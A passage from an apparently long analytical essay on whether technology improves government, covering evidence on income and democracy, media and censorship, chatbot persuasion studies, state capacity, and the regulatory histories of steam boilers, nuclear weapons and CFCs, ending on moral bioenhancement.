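Acemoglu and colleagues found that faster-growing countries did not, on average, become noticeably more democratic than the rest. They also tried to isolate changes in income that had nothing to do with politics, using past savings and the growth of trading partners. They found no evidence with either method that income affects democracy, though they admit that neither is a perfect test.

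The link between income and democracy reappears over 500 years, because the societies that grew fastest since 1500 also became the most democratic. Acemoglu and colleagues explain this by critical junctures, moments such as colonization when societies set out on different paths, some toward prosperity and democracy and others toward poverty and dictatorship. When they accounted for the date of independence, early limits on rulers and population density in 1500, the link disappeared among former European colonies. They concede that income might still promote democracy very slowly.

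Two papers have criticized the method. *Income and Democracy. A Comment on Acemoglu, Johnson, Robinson, and Yared (2008)* argues that this way of estimating the equation was bound to make income look unimportant, and that a small change reveals a strong effect. The objection is reasonable, because fixed effects discard the lasting differences between countries, where a slow influence of wealth would mostly appear. *Income, Democracy, and Critical Junctures* (2012) allows the effect of income to vary between countries, and finds significant effects that depend on a country's colonial history and early institutions.

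Neither reply weakens premise 4 much. If income promotes democracy over centuries, it works too slowly to keep up with a technology that doubles in capability every few years. If its effect depends on a country's existing institutions, growth alone does not improve government. Lipset's claim is most defensible in its original wording, since wealth could help a democracy last without helping to create one.

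Income is also an indirect measure of technology. A country can get rich by selling oil, and a dictatorship can buy phones. Lindvall (2017), in *Technology and Politics*, complained that political scientists had few careful studies of how particular technologies produced particular political results. Most of those he found concerned media and political participation, and researchers have since added several good studies.

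### Radio, mobile internet and censorship

German radio between the wars helped both democrats and Nazis, depending on who ran it. In *Radio and the Rise of the Nazis in Prewar Germany* (2015), Adena, Enikolopov and colleagues compared districts with strong and weak reception, which depended largely on terrain and distance to a transmitter. From 1929 the democratic government broadcast political news that favored its side, and the Nazi vote grew more slowly where people could hear the broadcasts. Even so, the party's national share rose from 2.6 percent in 1928 to 18.3 percent in 1930.

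Hitler took over Germany's radio stations after becoming chancellor in January 1933, and radio helped the Nazis in the election that March. Later it brought the party new members and encouraged people to denounce Jews to the authorities. This propaganda worked best where antisemitism had a long history, and it backfired where it had little. Condorcet had imagined many people owning presses, but radio in the 1930s depended on a few expensive transmitters, which a government could quickly seize.

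Mobile internet is closer to Condorcet's press, because almost anyone can publish on it. *3G Internet and Confidence in Government* (Guriev, Melnikov and Zhuravskaya, 2021) matched surveys of 840,537 people in 116 countries with the spread of 3G mobile networks between 2008 and 2017. It compared changes in opinion in regions that gained coverage with changes elsewhere. Approval of the government fell as coverage arrived, but only where the state did not censor the internet, and it fell more where the state censored newspapers and television. People with coverage also reacted more strongly to real corruption, such as the dealings exposed in the Panama Papers, a 2016 leak about offshore companies.

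Citizens therefore learned something true, as Condorcet hoped, but the political results were less encouraging. In Europe, the spread of 3G over the decade reduced governing parties' vote share by almost five percentage points. Populist parties gained, while nonpopulist opposition parties did not. Whether this improved government depends on what the populists did in office, which the study did not measure.

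An experiment in Beijing tested Condorcet's claim about the free corner of the earth. Chen and Yang (2019), in *The Impact of Media Censorship*, randomly selected some of about 1,800 university students to receive free access to a tool that bypasses China's internet censorship, and followed them for 18 months. Nearly half never used it, and those who did spent almost no time on blocked foreign news sites. A second group also received newsletters and small payments for answering quiz questions about foreign news. These students began reading foreign news and continued after the payments stopped. They learned facts that censors had hidden, trusted the government less, and were more likely to say they planned to leave China. Some paid to keep the tool once free access ended.

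Students told their roommates a little of what they learned. Chen and Yang calculated that the censorship could survive even if many more people got uncensored access. Condorcet was right that information changes minds and that censors can't block every route to it, but he assumed that people would look for it. Most of these students had grown up with censorship and did not know what it kept from them, so access alone changed very little.

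*A Systematic Review of Worldwide Causal and Correlational Evidence on Digital Media and Democracy* (Lorenz-Spreen, Oswald and colleagues, 2023) covers 496 studies. It does not combine them into a single effect size because they measure very different things. It finds that digital media are associated with more political participation and better access to information, especially in autocracies and new democracies, but also with less trust, more populism and more polarization, especially in established democracies. This suggests that $b$ may be positive in some countries and negative in others. Many of the studies are only correlational, though, and lower trust is a loss only if the institutions deserved trust.

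### Chatbots and political persuasion

Radio delivers one message to everyone, while an AI chatbot can answer each listener's objections. In *Persuading Voters Using Human–Artificial Intelligence Dialogues*, Lin, Czarnek and colleagues (2025) had people talk to a chatbot that argued for a candidate in a national election. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points toward her on a 100-point scale, about four times the effect of typical television ads in earlier campaigns. A chatbot arguing for Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points toward him. In Canada and Poland the next year, chatbots moved opposing voters by about 10 points. The chatbots relied mainly on factual claims and evidence, not all of it accurate.

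Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational Artificial Intelligence*, tested what makes a chatbot persuasive by having almost 77,000 people in Britain discuss 707 political issues with 19 models. Extra training aimed at persuasion made a model as much as 51 percent more persuasive, and instructions on how to argue made it as much as 27 percent more persuasive. Tailoring the message to the individual helped much less. The chatbots persuaded best when they made many factual claims, and the methods that made them more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

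These effects would probably be smaller in real campaigns. The researchers paid people to have the conversation, while most voters will not choose to argue with a chatbot about a candidate they dislike. Both sides could also use chatbots, and their effects might partly cancel out. However, the models in these experiments are weaker than those of late 2026, and many people now consult chatbots without being paid to.

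The same method can also correct mistaken beliefs. In *Durably Reducing Conspiracy Beliefs through Dialogues with AI*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024) had a chatbot argue with more than 2,000 Americans against a conspiracy theory each of them believed. Their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, and the drop lasted at least two months. As with German radio, much depends on who decides what the machine argues for, which the technology does not determine.

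### When technology strengthens the state

Technical progress has strengthened states much more reliably than it has restrained them. Cannon led some rulers to build tax systems, and facial recognition helped Chinese police contain protest. Peaceful technologies have strengthened states too. By stagecoach, the trip from Vienna to Trieste, the Austrian empire's main port, took at least five days. By 1892 the train took about 13 hours, and a telegram could arrive within minutes. Lindvall argues that this changed what governments could attempt. Every school system in Western Europe was under local control until the 1870s, and he suggests that national governments could not have run schools directly before they had railways and telegraphs.

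The best modern evidence comes from an experiment in India. For *Building State Capacity* (2016), Muralidharan, Niehaus and Sukhtankar worked with the state of Andhra Pradesh while it introduced payment cards that checked identity by fingerprint. The cards were for pensioners and for people in a public employment program, whose wages officials often stole. The 157 subdistricts, with 19 million people, received the system in random order, so the researchers could compare early areas with late ones.

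In areas with the cards, workers in the employment program collected their wages faster and more predictably, and their earnings from the program rose by 24 percent. The share of money that disappeared between the government and the workers fell by 12.7 percentage points, or about 41 percent. The time workers saved was worth as much as the whole system cost, and most people preferred the cards. These gains came even though only about half of payments had moved to the new system after two years.

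These cards helped the government enforce its decisions and also restrained petty officials. But the state government wanted to stop the theft and had decided not to cut off people who had no card. The same three economists later studied a stricter system in another Indian state, Jharkhand, where people had to prove their identity by fingerprint to receive subsidized food. In an experiment covering 15 million beneficiaries, the requirement by itself did not reduce theft, and it cut benefits by 10 percent for people who had not registered an identity number. When the state later used the new data to reduce shipments to shops, theft fell sharply, but some legitimate recipients also received less food.

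Lindvall warns against assuming that governments adopt technology because it is efficient, since a ruling party may refuse a tool that would help its opponents. The Jharkhand case suggests that governments also decide which errors matter, because officials have to trade off excluding cheats against protecting the honest poor.

Premise 4 should therefore be split. Technology often makes a government better able to know, decide and enforce, if the government wants to use it that way. There is little evidence that technology reliably makes powerful people more restrained, and some evidence that it helps them avoid restraint.

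### Democracy's decline since 2005

The longest-running hope for digital technology was that it would spread democracy around the world. The V-Dem Institute at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden asks more than 4,200 scholars and other experts to rate countries on hundreds of features of democracy. Its main index combines free elections with civil liberties, the rule of law, and checks on the government by parliament and courts. Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, compare two years:

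| | 2005 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Share of people living in autocracies | 50% | 74% |
| Share living in liberal democracies, which also have strong checks on government | 17% | 7% |
| Countries becoming more autocratic | 12 | 44 |
| Countries becoming more democratic | 27 | 18 |

At the end of 2025 the world had 92 autocracies and 87 democracies. Freedom of expression was the worst-affected part of democracy and declined in 44 countries. The United States lost its status as a liberal democracy for the first time in over 50 years. Its elections remained largely intact, but experts' rating of Congress's power to check the president fell by a third in one year.

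The size of the decline depends on whether countries are weighted by population. If every country counts equally, democracy is 10 percent below its 2012 peak and back at its 1995 level. If countries are weighted by population, it is 30 percent below its 2003 peak and back at its 1978 level. India has a little under a fifth of the world's people, and V-Dem's experts rated it a democracy in 2005 and an autocracy in 2025. That change accounts for most of the rise in the share of people living under autocracy. It is important if the experts are right, but it doesn't mean that democracy has collapsed in most countries. The index also relies on judgment, although the experts follow common definitions.

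New technology did not guarantee political progress between 2005 and 2025. Billions of people got smartphones and internet access in those years, but democracy declined by every one of V-Dem's worldwide averages.

We can't conclude from the trend that technology caused the decline. China's rise, wars, migration and the 2008 financial crisis all happened in the same two decades, and nobody knows how democracy would have fared without the internet. It might have declined faster. A worldwide average has no comparison group, so studies like the one on 3G, which reached some regions before others, are better evidence about causes than the global figures. The index is also a poor measure of state capacity, because a government can inspect factories and pay pensions efficiently while jailing its critics.

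## Steam boilers, nuclear weapons and ozone: three attempts to catch up

If technology does not reliably improve government, people have to close the gap deliberately, and sometimes they do. Steam boilers on American rivers, nuclear weapons, and the chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) once used in refrigerators and spray cans all spread before anyone had written rules for them. Governments later tried to control each one, with very different results.

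| | Boilers on the western rivers | Nuclear weapons | CFCs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1811 | July 1945 | about 1930 |
| First known harm | 1816 | August 1945 | 1985 |
| First rule | 1838 | 1959, for Antarctica only | late 1970s |
| First rule that worked | 1852 | 1963 for fallout, 1970 for the spread of weapons | 1987, tightened from 1990 |

### Boilers on the western rivers

The first steamboat on the western rivers, the Mississippi and its tributaries, set out in 1811, and by 1816 boilers were exploding. *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi, 1994) cites an estimate of some 3,270 deaths across the United States by 1848. Congress took up the problem in 1824, after the *Aetna* blew up in New York harbor and killed 13 people. House members discussed banning high-pressure engines, but they knew almost nothing about engines or boilers, according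 to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*, and dropped the idea.

In 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded near Memphis and killed about 60 people. The House still passed no rule, but it asked the Treasury to investigate. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, to run experiments, in what historians consider the first federal grant for scientific research. Between 1831 and 1836 a team under Alexander Dallas Bache tested boilers and blew some up in a quarry. According to one popular theory, water in a hot boiler split into hydrogen and oxygen, and the hydrogen exploded. According to another, water pumped into an overheated boiler flashed into steam at enormous pressure. Bache's team disproved both and showed that a boiler could burst without any sudden rise in pressure.

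The knowledge spread slowly. The Institute printed only 500 copies of its report, apart from the version in its own journal, and people were still arguing about the causes of explosions ten years later. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents issued a study with long extracts from the report and printed 10,000 copies.

Congress finally acted in 1838, after an explosion on the *Moselle* killed 151 people near Cincinnati. The resulting law, the first federal safety regulation, required inspections twice a year but did not specify what inspectors should check. Their only income from the work was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each visit. Inspections were often careless or fraudulent, and even an honest inspector could not find a weak boiler by looking at it. The law also made an explosion evidence of negligence in court, but few victims sued, partly because many owners had too little money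 to be worth suing.

The 1852 law corrected most of these faults:

- The government, not the owners, now paid for inspections, through a new Steamboat Inspection Service.
- Inspectors had to fill each boiler with water once a year and raise the pressure to one and a half times its working level, which in turn could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch.
- They could order changes at any time and license engineers and pilots.
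- Boats needed safety valves, one of them in a locked case so that the crew could not tamper with it, and an adequate supply of water to the boiler.

Owners on the western rivers supported much of this. They wanted the government to pay, and a licensing rule stopped competitors from saving money by hiring unqualified engineers.

#### Did the law reduce deaths?

John G. Burke, a historian of technology, argued in 1966 that an unregulated industry had failed and that disasters forced a reluctant Congress to step in. Langlois and colleagues object that steamboats had been getting safer all along. They estimated deaths per person-mile, meaning one passenger or crew member traveling one mile. Multiplying their yearly rates by their traffic estimates gives these averages:

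| Years | Explosions a year | Deaths a year | Deaths per million person-miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–1838 | 8 | 92 | 0.25 |
| 1839–1852 | 11 | 111 | 0.09 |
| 1853–1860 | 6 | 72 | 0.03 |

Before 1852, travel became safer per mile, but traffic grew so fast that more people died every year. The public responded to this rising death toll, which, as Langlois and colleagues rightly argue, does not show that boilers were becoming more dangerous.

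They credit the improvement mainly to craftsmen. Most explosions happened at or near a dock, because the pump that fed water to the boiler ran off the main engine and stopped when the boat did, while the fire kept burning. Around 1850, many boats adopted the "doctor pump", which kept working at the dock. Better gauges and stronger boiler ends came into use at about the same time. Ownership also became more concentrated, which probably gave owners more reason to supervise their crews.

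The improvement looks less steady in their data than they suggest. The death rate was 0.08 in 1839–1844 and 0.10 in 1845–1852, so it had stopped falling before the second law. It had dropped by more than three-quarters between 1838 and 1839, just after the first law, although their statistical test found no significant effect of that law.

The 1852 law clearly helped. If explosions had followed their earlier trend, about 130 boilers would have blown up between 1853 and 1860, but only 47 did. Langlois and colleagues also ran the analysis as if the law had come in 1848 or 1850, and found no effect at those dates. Eight years is a short period, and the new pumps were spreading at the same time, so the law probably doesn't account for the whole difference. Not all of the new safety equipment succeeded, either. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt 2008) describes the failure of the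 Evans safety guard, which the Treasury introduced, and working engineers' resistance to it.

Experiments, better equipment and inspection each helped make boilers safer. The government took 36 years from the first deaths to pass a law that worked, but only the last 14 of those years came after it had passed a bad one. Ignorance caused the delay at first, and the bad law's poor design prolonged it. Congress fixed the design by changing how inspectors were paid and giving them a test that a boiler could fail.

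### International control of the atom

A national government could order a riverboat into dock, but nobody had that power over countries that wanted nuclear weapons, so some people proposed to create it. *Silicon Sovereigns* (2026), a review essay that covers Waqar Zaidi's history of these schemes, describes a precedent from the 1930s, when American and British campaigners wanted an international air force to keep the peace. By 1944 diplomats had reduced this idea to a promise that countries would lend forces to the new United Nations when asked.

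In March 1946 a committee under Dean Acheson of the US State Department published a plan for atomic energy. David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, chaired the expert panel that wrote it, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer shaped much of its reasoning. The panel concluded that inspection alone would fail. A country that mines uranium, enriches it and runs reactors for electricity does most of the work of making a bomb, so inspectors would have to judge its intentions.

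The Acheson-Lilienthal report therefore proposed that an international authority own the uranium mines, the enrichment plants and the reactors that make plutonium. Countries could run less dangerous facilities under license. An inspector who found a national enrichment plant would then know that the country had broken the rules, whatever it said the plant was for. The authority would spread its plants among many countries, so that if one country seized the plants on its territory, the others would have warning and time to respond.

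In June 1946 the financier Bernard Baruch presented a revised version to the United Nations. He added punishments for violators that no permanent member of the Security Council could veto. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of its stock once the system was working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed that countries first ban the bomb and destroy existing ones within three months. He also wanted to keep the veto. At the end of the year ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained. The plan got no further, and the Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949.

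Some historians blame the plan's failure on Baruch's attack on the veto, which gave Moscow an easy reason to refuse. A softer version would probably have failed too. Stalin had already ordered a crash program to build a bomb. The plan asked the Soviet Union to open its territory to foreign inspectors and end that program at once, while the United States kept its bombs for an unspecified period and its knowledge permanently. The United States also tested two bombs at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific that July, in the middle of the negotiations.

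### Treaties without a world authority

Governments then settled for narrower rules. In 1954 an American nuclear test in the Pacific spread radioactive ash over a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the crew died. Scientists later found strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, in children's teeth. In 1963 the United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed, after less than two weeks of talks, to stop testing in the atmosphere, in space and under water.

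The negotiators left out underground tests because they couldn't agree on how to check them. An explosion in the atmosphere leaves debris that aircraft can collect far away, but a small underground explosion could be mistaken for an earthquake. The Americans wanted about seven inspections a year on Soviet soil, and the Soviets offered two or three. The treaty ended most of the fallout but not the arms race, because the superpowers moved their tests underground. France and China did not sign, and they tested in the atmosphere until 1974 and 1980 respectively.

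The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, recognizes five nuclear-armed states, which promise to negotiate on disarmament. All other members promise not to acquire nuclear weapons, in return for access to civilian nuclear technology, and they accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency. Each declares its nuclear material, and the inspectors check the accounts, take samples, and leave seals and cameras in place. They aim to notice within about a month if 8 kilograms of separated plutonium, roughly enough for a first bomb, is missing.

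This system checks what a country has declared. In 1991 inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons program beside the sites they had been visiting. In 1997 the agency responded with the Additional Protocol, an agreement that gives inspectors access to more places and lets them take samples that could reveal hidden work. The system still depends on countries staying in the treaty. North Korea withdrew in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

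In March 1963 President John F. Kennedy said he feared there could be 10 nuclear powers by 1970 and 15 or 20 by 1975. By 1975 six countries had exploded a nuclear device, and Israel probably had weapons as well. Today nine countries have nuclear weapons. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, and Ukraine, Belarus and Kazakhstan gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

The treaty deserves only part of the credit. Kennedy meant his numbers to alarm people into acting, since he was warning what would happen "unless we are successful". Bombs are also expensive, and the United States promised to defend allies such as West Germany and Japan and put heavy pressure on South Korea and Taiwan when they explored building their own. But these other causes depended partly on the treaty, because a country finds it easier to give up a bomb if inspectors can tell it whether its neighbor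 has done the same.

### Success or luck?

No country has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945, and the world's arsenals have shrunk from about 70,000 warheads in 1986 to about 12,000. Governments also learned from their scares. After the Cuban missile crisis, the United States and the Soviet Union set up a direct line between Washington and Moscow, and weapons designers added locks and made bombs less likely to explode in an accident. On this reading, ordinary diplomacy and engineering controlled nuclear weapons, and the planners of 1946 were wrong to think that only an international authority could.

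The other reading starts from the accidents:

- In January 1961 a bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A safety supervisor at the weapons laboratory Sandia later concluded that one low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.
- In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine that carried a nuclear torpedo. By some of the crew's accounts, the captain wanted to arm it and another officer, Vasili Arkhipov, talked him out of it. Others remember it less dramatically.
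- In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported five American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged that a real attack would be larger and reported a false alarm. Sunlight reflected from clouds had fooled the satellites.

Some of these escapes involved more than luck, because Arkhipov and Petrov used power with restraint, the fourth ability that makes up political capacity. But no institution had ensured that they would be the ones on duty.

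We can use the 81 years without a nuclear war to judge how high the yearly risk might be. If that risk is $p$ every year, the chance of getting through all 81 years without one is $(1-p)^{81}$.

| Yearly chance of nuclear war | Chance of 81 years without one | Chance of at least one war in the next 100 years |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 92% | 10% |
| 1% | 44% | 63% |
| 4% | 4% | 98% |

The absence of nuclear war so far makes a yearly risk of 4 percent or more hard to believe. But a yearly risk of 1 percent would have produced the same record nearly half the time, and it would make nuclear war more likely than not over a century. The real risk also changes from year to year, so the table is only a rough guide. The evidence supports the claim that the rules reduced the number of nuclear states, but it can't show that they made nuclear war unlikely.

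### The end of New START

The rules can also weaken while the weapons stay the same. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each and let each inspect the other's bases. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *Nukes Without Limits*, the main benefit of such a treaty is predictability, which helps both sides avoid dangerous and expensive build-ups.

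Verification broke down years before the treaty expired. The two countries stopped inspections in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed them. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Aftermath* reports that the US government suspected Russia of slightly exceeding the warhead limit for parts of 2024. In September 2025 Moscow offered to respect the limits for one more year, without verification. President Donald Trump told a reporter that this sounded like a good idea but never formally replied, and the treaty expired on February 5, 2026. The Arms Control Association's *The End of New START and What's Next?* (2026) points out that there are now no legally binding limits on the two largest arsenals, for the first time in decades.

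Within hours of the expiry, the Pentagon announced that the two countries would restore high-level military contacts, which had stopped in 2021 (The Moscow Times, *US and Russia Shrug as Landmark Nuclear Treaty Expires*, 2026). Washington says it wants talks that include China, whose arsenal is much smaller but growing. An attempt to bring China in failed in 2020, and a 2023 meeting between US and Chinese officials led to no lasting dialogue (Arms Control Association, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). In late September 2026 the Kremlin's spokesman complained that talks on a replacement treaty should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

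On November 19 Trump, Vladimir Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen, the first joint meeting of the three leaders. They reaffirmed that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought" and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The full text, Xinhua's *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), gives nuclear matters two sentences, in the last of four points, after UN reform, refined petroleum and the International Criminal Court. Gulf News' *'No winners in nuclear war'* notes that it sets no deadline, negotiating format or commitment to a new treaty. The declaration is a welcome statement of intent, particularly because it includes China. But Ronald Reagan and Mikhail Gorbachev used almost the same words in 1985, and two years later they signed a treaty that eliminated a whole class of missiles under the observation of inspectors.

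### The ozone layer

In 1974 two chemists, Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland, argued that CFCs would damage the ozone layer, which protects life from ultraviolet light. CFCs are so stable that nothing near the ground breaks them down, so they drift up to the stratosphere. There ultraviolet light splits off chlorine atoms, which react with ozone:

$$\mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_3} \rightarrow \mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O_2}$$

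$$\mathrm{ClO} + \mathrm{O} \rightarrow \mathrm{Cl} + \mathrm{O_2}$$

The chlorine atom comes out unchanged and can start again, so a single atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

The United States and a few other countries banned most CFC spray cans in the late 1970s, before anyone had observed damage to the ozone layer. This was easy because other propellants worked, but most other uses of CFCs continued. In March 1985 governments signed a convention in Vienna that promised research and cooperation but no cuts. Two months later British scientists reported a severe springtime loss of ozone over Antarctica, which no model had predicted. On September 16, 1987, before scientists agreed on what caused the ozone hole, countries adopted the Montreal Protocol, which would halve CFC production and use in rich countries by the end of the century.

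The cuts agreed in the 1987 Montreal Protocol alone would have let chlorine in the atmosphere keep rising. The protocol worked because its members had agreed to review it regularly and could tighten it without negotiating a new treaty. In London in 1990 they replaced the cuts with a complete phase-out and set up a fund to help poorer countries pay for the change. Members also restricted trade in CFCs with countries outside the protocol, so a country that stayed out would lose suppliers and customers. Every country has ratified the protocol.

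The chemical industry changed its position too. DuPont, the largest producer, had opposed regulation and cut back its research on substitutes around 1980, when new rules looked unlikely. In 1986 it said substitutes could be ready in about five years if governments created a market for them, and it supported international limits. American producers already faced rules at home and preferred ones that also bound their competitors abroad. The US government had a simpler reason to agree. An official 1988 estimate, cited by the economist Scott Barrett, found that limiting CFCs would cost the country about $21 billion, while the benefits, mostly from fewer skin cancers, would exceed $1 trillion even if no other country took part.

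### Recovery, and what the rule missed

The latest full scientific assessment, from 2022, projects that if current policies continue, ozone will return to its 1980 level by around 2066 over the Antarctic, 2045 over the Arctic and 2040 elsewhere, according to the World Meteorological Organization's *Small and short-lived 2025 ozone hole confirms long-term recovery trend*. Ozone-destroying substances in the Antarctic stratosphere have already fallen by about a third since their peak around 2000. The next full assessment is due at the end of 2026, according to *Scientific Assessment of Ozone Depletion* (2026) from NOAA, the US agency for oceans and the atmosphere.

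The 2025 ozone hole was small, but NOAA (2026) reported that the 2026 hole was the seventh-largest in 48 years of monitoring. Unusually strong winds around Antarctica kept the air cold and helped chlorine destroy ozone over a larger area. The agency's scientists still expect the layer to recover later this century. They estimate that the 2026 hole would have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger if the air had contained as much chlorine and bromine as it did in 2000. Weather changes the size of the hole so much that neither year's hole is much evidence of the treaty's effect.

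A more serious concern is the protocol's loophole for feedstock, the chemicals that factories use as raw material for other products. Negotiators exempted these chemicals because they expected that only about 0.5 percent would leak and that use would decline. But use grew by 163 percent between 2000 and 2024, and about 3.6 percent now escapes, according to a *Nature Communications* study described in Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026). The study estimates that these leaks could delay ozone recovery in the middle latitudes by about seven years, to around 2073. The assessment gives a much earlier date, 2040, apparently because the study and the assessment measure recovery differently, so the seven-year delay is the more useful figure.

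The substitutes for CFCs also caused problems. Industry moved first to HCFCs, which damage ozone less, and then to HFCs, which don't damage it but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016, governments agreed to cut HFCs. The International Ozone Commission's *World Ozone Day 2026* (2026) cites an estimate that these cuts will avoid 0.3 to 0.5°C of warming by 2100.

Verification has depended heavily on scientists outside the treaty's reporting system. Countries report their own production, and someone who cheats will not report it. In 2018 researchers announced that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. Researchers then used air samples from stations in Korea and Japan to trace much of the increase to eastern China. China's government cracked down, and emissions fell again within about two years. The World Meteorological Organization now warns that the ozone monitoring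 network is shrinking, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

### When rules catch up

People obey a rule when it pays them to, and a simple inequality shows what that depends on. Suppose someone gains $c$ by breaking a rule, and others discover it with probability $q$. If they do, the violator pays a penalty $s$ and loses a benefit $B$, which is what it gains from everyone else keeping the rule. It will comply if

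$$q\,(B+s) \ge c.$$

If $B$ is 30, $s$ is 10 and $c$ is 10, inspectors need to catch one violation in four. If a cheap substitute reduces $c$ to 2, one in twenty is enough. But if $c$ is 50, no inspection system will work, because violators gain even if they are certain to be caught. The Soviet Union was probably in that position in 1946.

The three histories suggest five conditions, each of which affects a part of the inequality:

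- Visible harm makes people value the rule, which raises $B$, and it makes voters demand penalties.
- With few producers, inspectors have fewer places to watch, which raises $q$. Each producer also knows that its own cheating could end the agreement.
- Verifiable compliance raises $q$ directly.
- Available substitutes lower $c$.
- Producers or rivals who gain from the rule have a small $c$, or even a negative one, and will help to enforce it on others.

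Separating the nuclear case into its parts makes the comparison more informative:

| | Boilers, 1852 | Nuclear test fallout, 1963 | Spread of nuclear weapons, 1970 | US and Russian arsenals, 2026 | CFCs, 1987 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Yes | Yes | Partly | Not since 1945 | By instruments |
| Few producers | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Verifiable | Yes | Yes | Mostly | Not since 2020 | Mostly |
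| Substitutes | Safer equipment | Underground tests | An ally's protection | None | Within a few years |
| Someone gains | Boat owners | All three signers | States with weapons and their neighbors | Disputed | Large producers |
| Result | Worked | Mostly worked | Mostly worked | No limits | Worked |

Verification seems the most important factor, because it changed in the boiler case while most other things stayed the same. The harm was as visible in 1838 as in 1852, and the number of boats only grew, but inspectors gained a real test and an income that did not come from the owners. New START is further evidence, since its inspections ended nearly six years before its limits did. A national government can apparently cope with many producers. Their number matters more between countries, where nobody can order a producer to stop.

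The conditions in the list are connected. DuPont's substitutes were years away in 1986 because the company had seen no reason to develop them, and the prospect of a rule gave it a reason. A government that waits until substitutes are available may therefore wait a long time.

Depending on visible harm to prompt regulation is worrying. Regulators could learn from one boiler explosion before the next, but a first nuclear war between large powers might leave nobody able to write the rules. The ozone case is somewhat reassuring, because the damage could be detected only with scientific instruments, and governments imposed the first bans before scientists had detected any.

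### How far to trust the five conditions

Three chosen cases can't prove that these conditions matter. Five conditions that are each present or absent can combine in 32 ways, but the table has only five columns, three of which come from the same history. All three cases are famous partly because somebody eventually wrote rules for them, so the sample leaves out technologies that nobody ever regulated well and those that turned out to need no rules. It is also easier to find conditions when the outcome is already known. A skeptic could fairly change several entries in the table, such as whether compliance with the CFC ban was verifiable before air samples exposed the cheating.

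Leaded gasoline provides a rough check from outside the three cases. Thomas Midgley, who later helped to invent CFCs, discovered in 1921 that a lead compound stopped engines from knocking. In 1924 five workers died of lead poisoning at a refinery in New Jersey. Very few companies made the compound, anyone could test gasoline for it, and alcohol was a known alternative. Four of the five conditions were more or less present, but the United States did not begin to phase out lead until the 1970s, and Algeria, the last country to sell leaded gasoline for cars, stopped in 2021. The missing condition was a producer who gained from a rule. The American phase-out became much easier when car makers fitted catalytic converters to meet new pollution limits. Lead ruins the converters, so the car industry needed unleaded fuel.

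This case fits the fifth condition well but, like the others, it was hand-picked. A proper test would sample dangerous technologies without looking at how they turned out, and have people who don't know the outcomes judge which conditions each one met.

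## Three general remedies: better people, stronger government, slower technology

A boiler safety law doesn't protect people from the next dangerous invention, so some writers look for a remedy that would work for any technology. The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu want to improve people's moral motives. Another philosopher, Nick Bostrom, asks what far stronger policing and world government could achieve. Others would slow dangerous technologies or develop protective ones first.

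### Better people

Savulescu and Persson (2012), in *Unfit for the future*, an article drawn from their book of the same name, start from human evolution. Their argument has five premises:

1. For most of their history humans lived in groups of 150 people at most, with tools that affected only their surroundings. Their moral feelings suit that life.
2. It is easier to harm people than to benefit them, and science has increased the power to harm until a few people could kill millions.
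3. Ordinary moral feelings do not hold this power in check. People care most about those close to them and about the near future, and they feel little responsibility for damage that millions cause together.
4. Moral education has improved people only modestly since the time of Confucius, Buddha and Socrates.
5. Altruism and the sense of justice have a partly biological basis, so drugs, genetic changes or devices that act on the brain might strengthen them.

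They conclude that researchers should look for such methods, which they call moral bioenhancement, to use alongside education. Their reply to a critic, *The Irrelevance of a Moral Right to Privacy for Biomedical Moral Enhancement*, argues that treating a few leaders would not be enough, because a society changes only if most of its members do.

Savulescu and Persson don't expect democracy to solve the problem without moral improvement. They argue that on climate change, voters' bias toward their own time and place probably makes them more likely to be wrong than right. Optimists sometimes appeal to Condorcet's jury theorem, by which a majority of 10,001 independent voters will be right about 98 percent of the time if each has a 51 percent chance of choosing the right policy. If each has a 49 percent chance, the majority will be right only about 2 percent of the time. Savulescu and Persson's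 pessimism has exceptions, such as the early American ban on most CFC spray cans, which cost voters almost nothing.

Premise 5 is the weakest. Persson and Savulescu cite the lower rate of violent crime among women and similarities between identical twins, but a drug may not be able to safely change a trait just because it is partly inherited. They admit that the methods may come too late or never. The book gives enhancement itself only one chapter, according to *Book review* (2012) on Kaj Sotala's website. A decade later, *Towards a systematic evaluation of moral bioenhancement* still found "virtually no consensus" on any aspect of the subject, including what would count as a moral improvement.

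#### Harris on freedom

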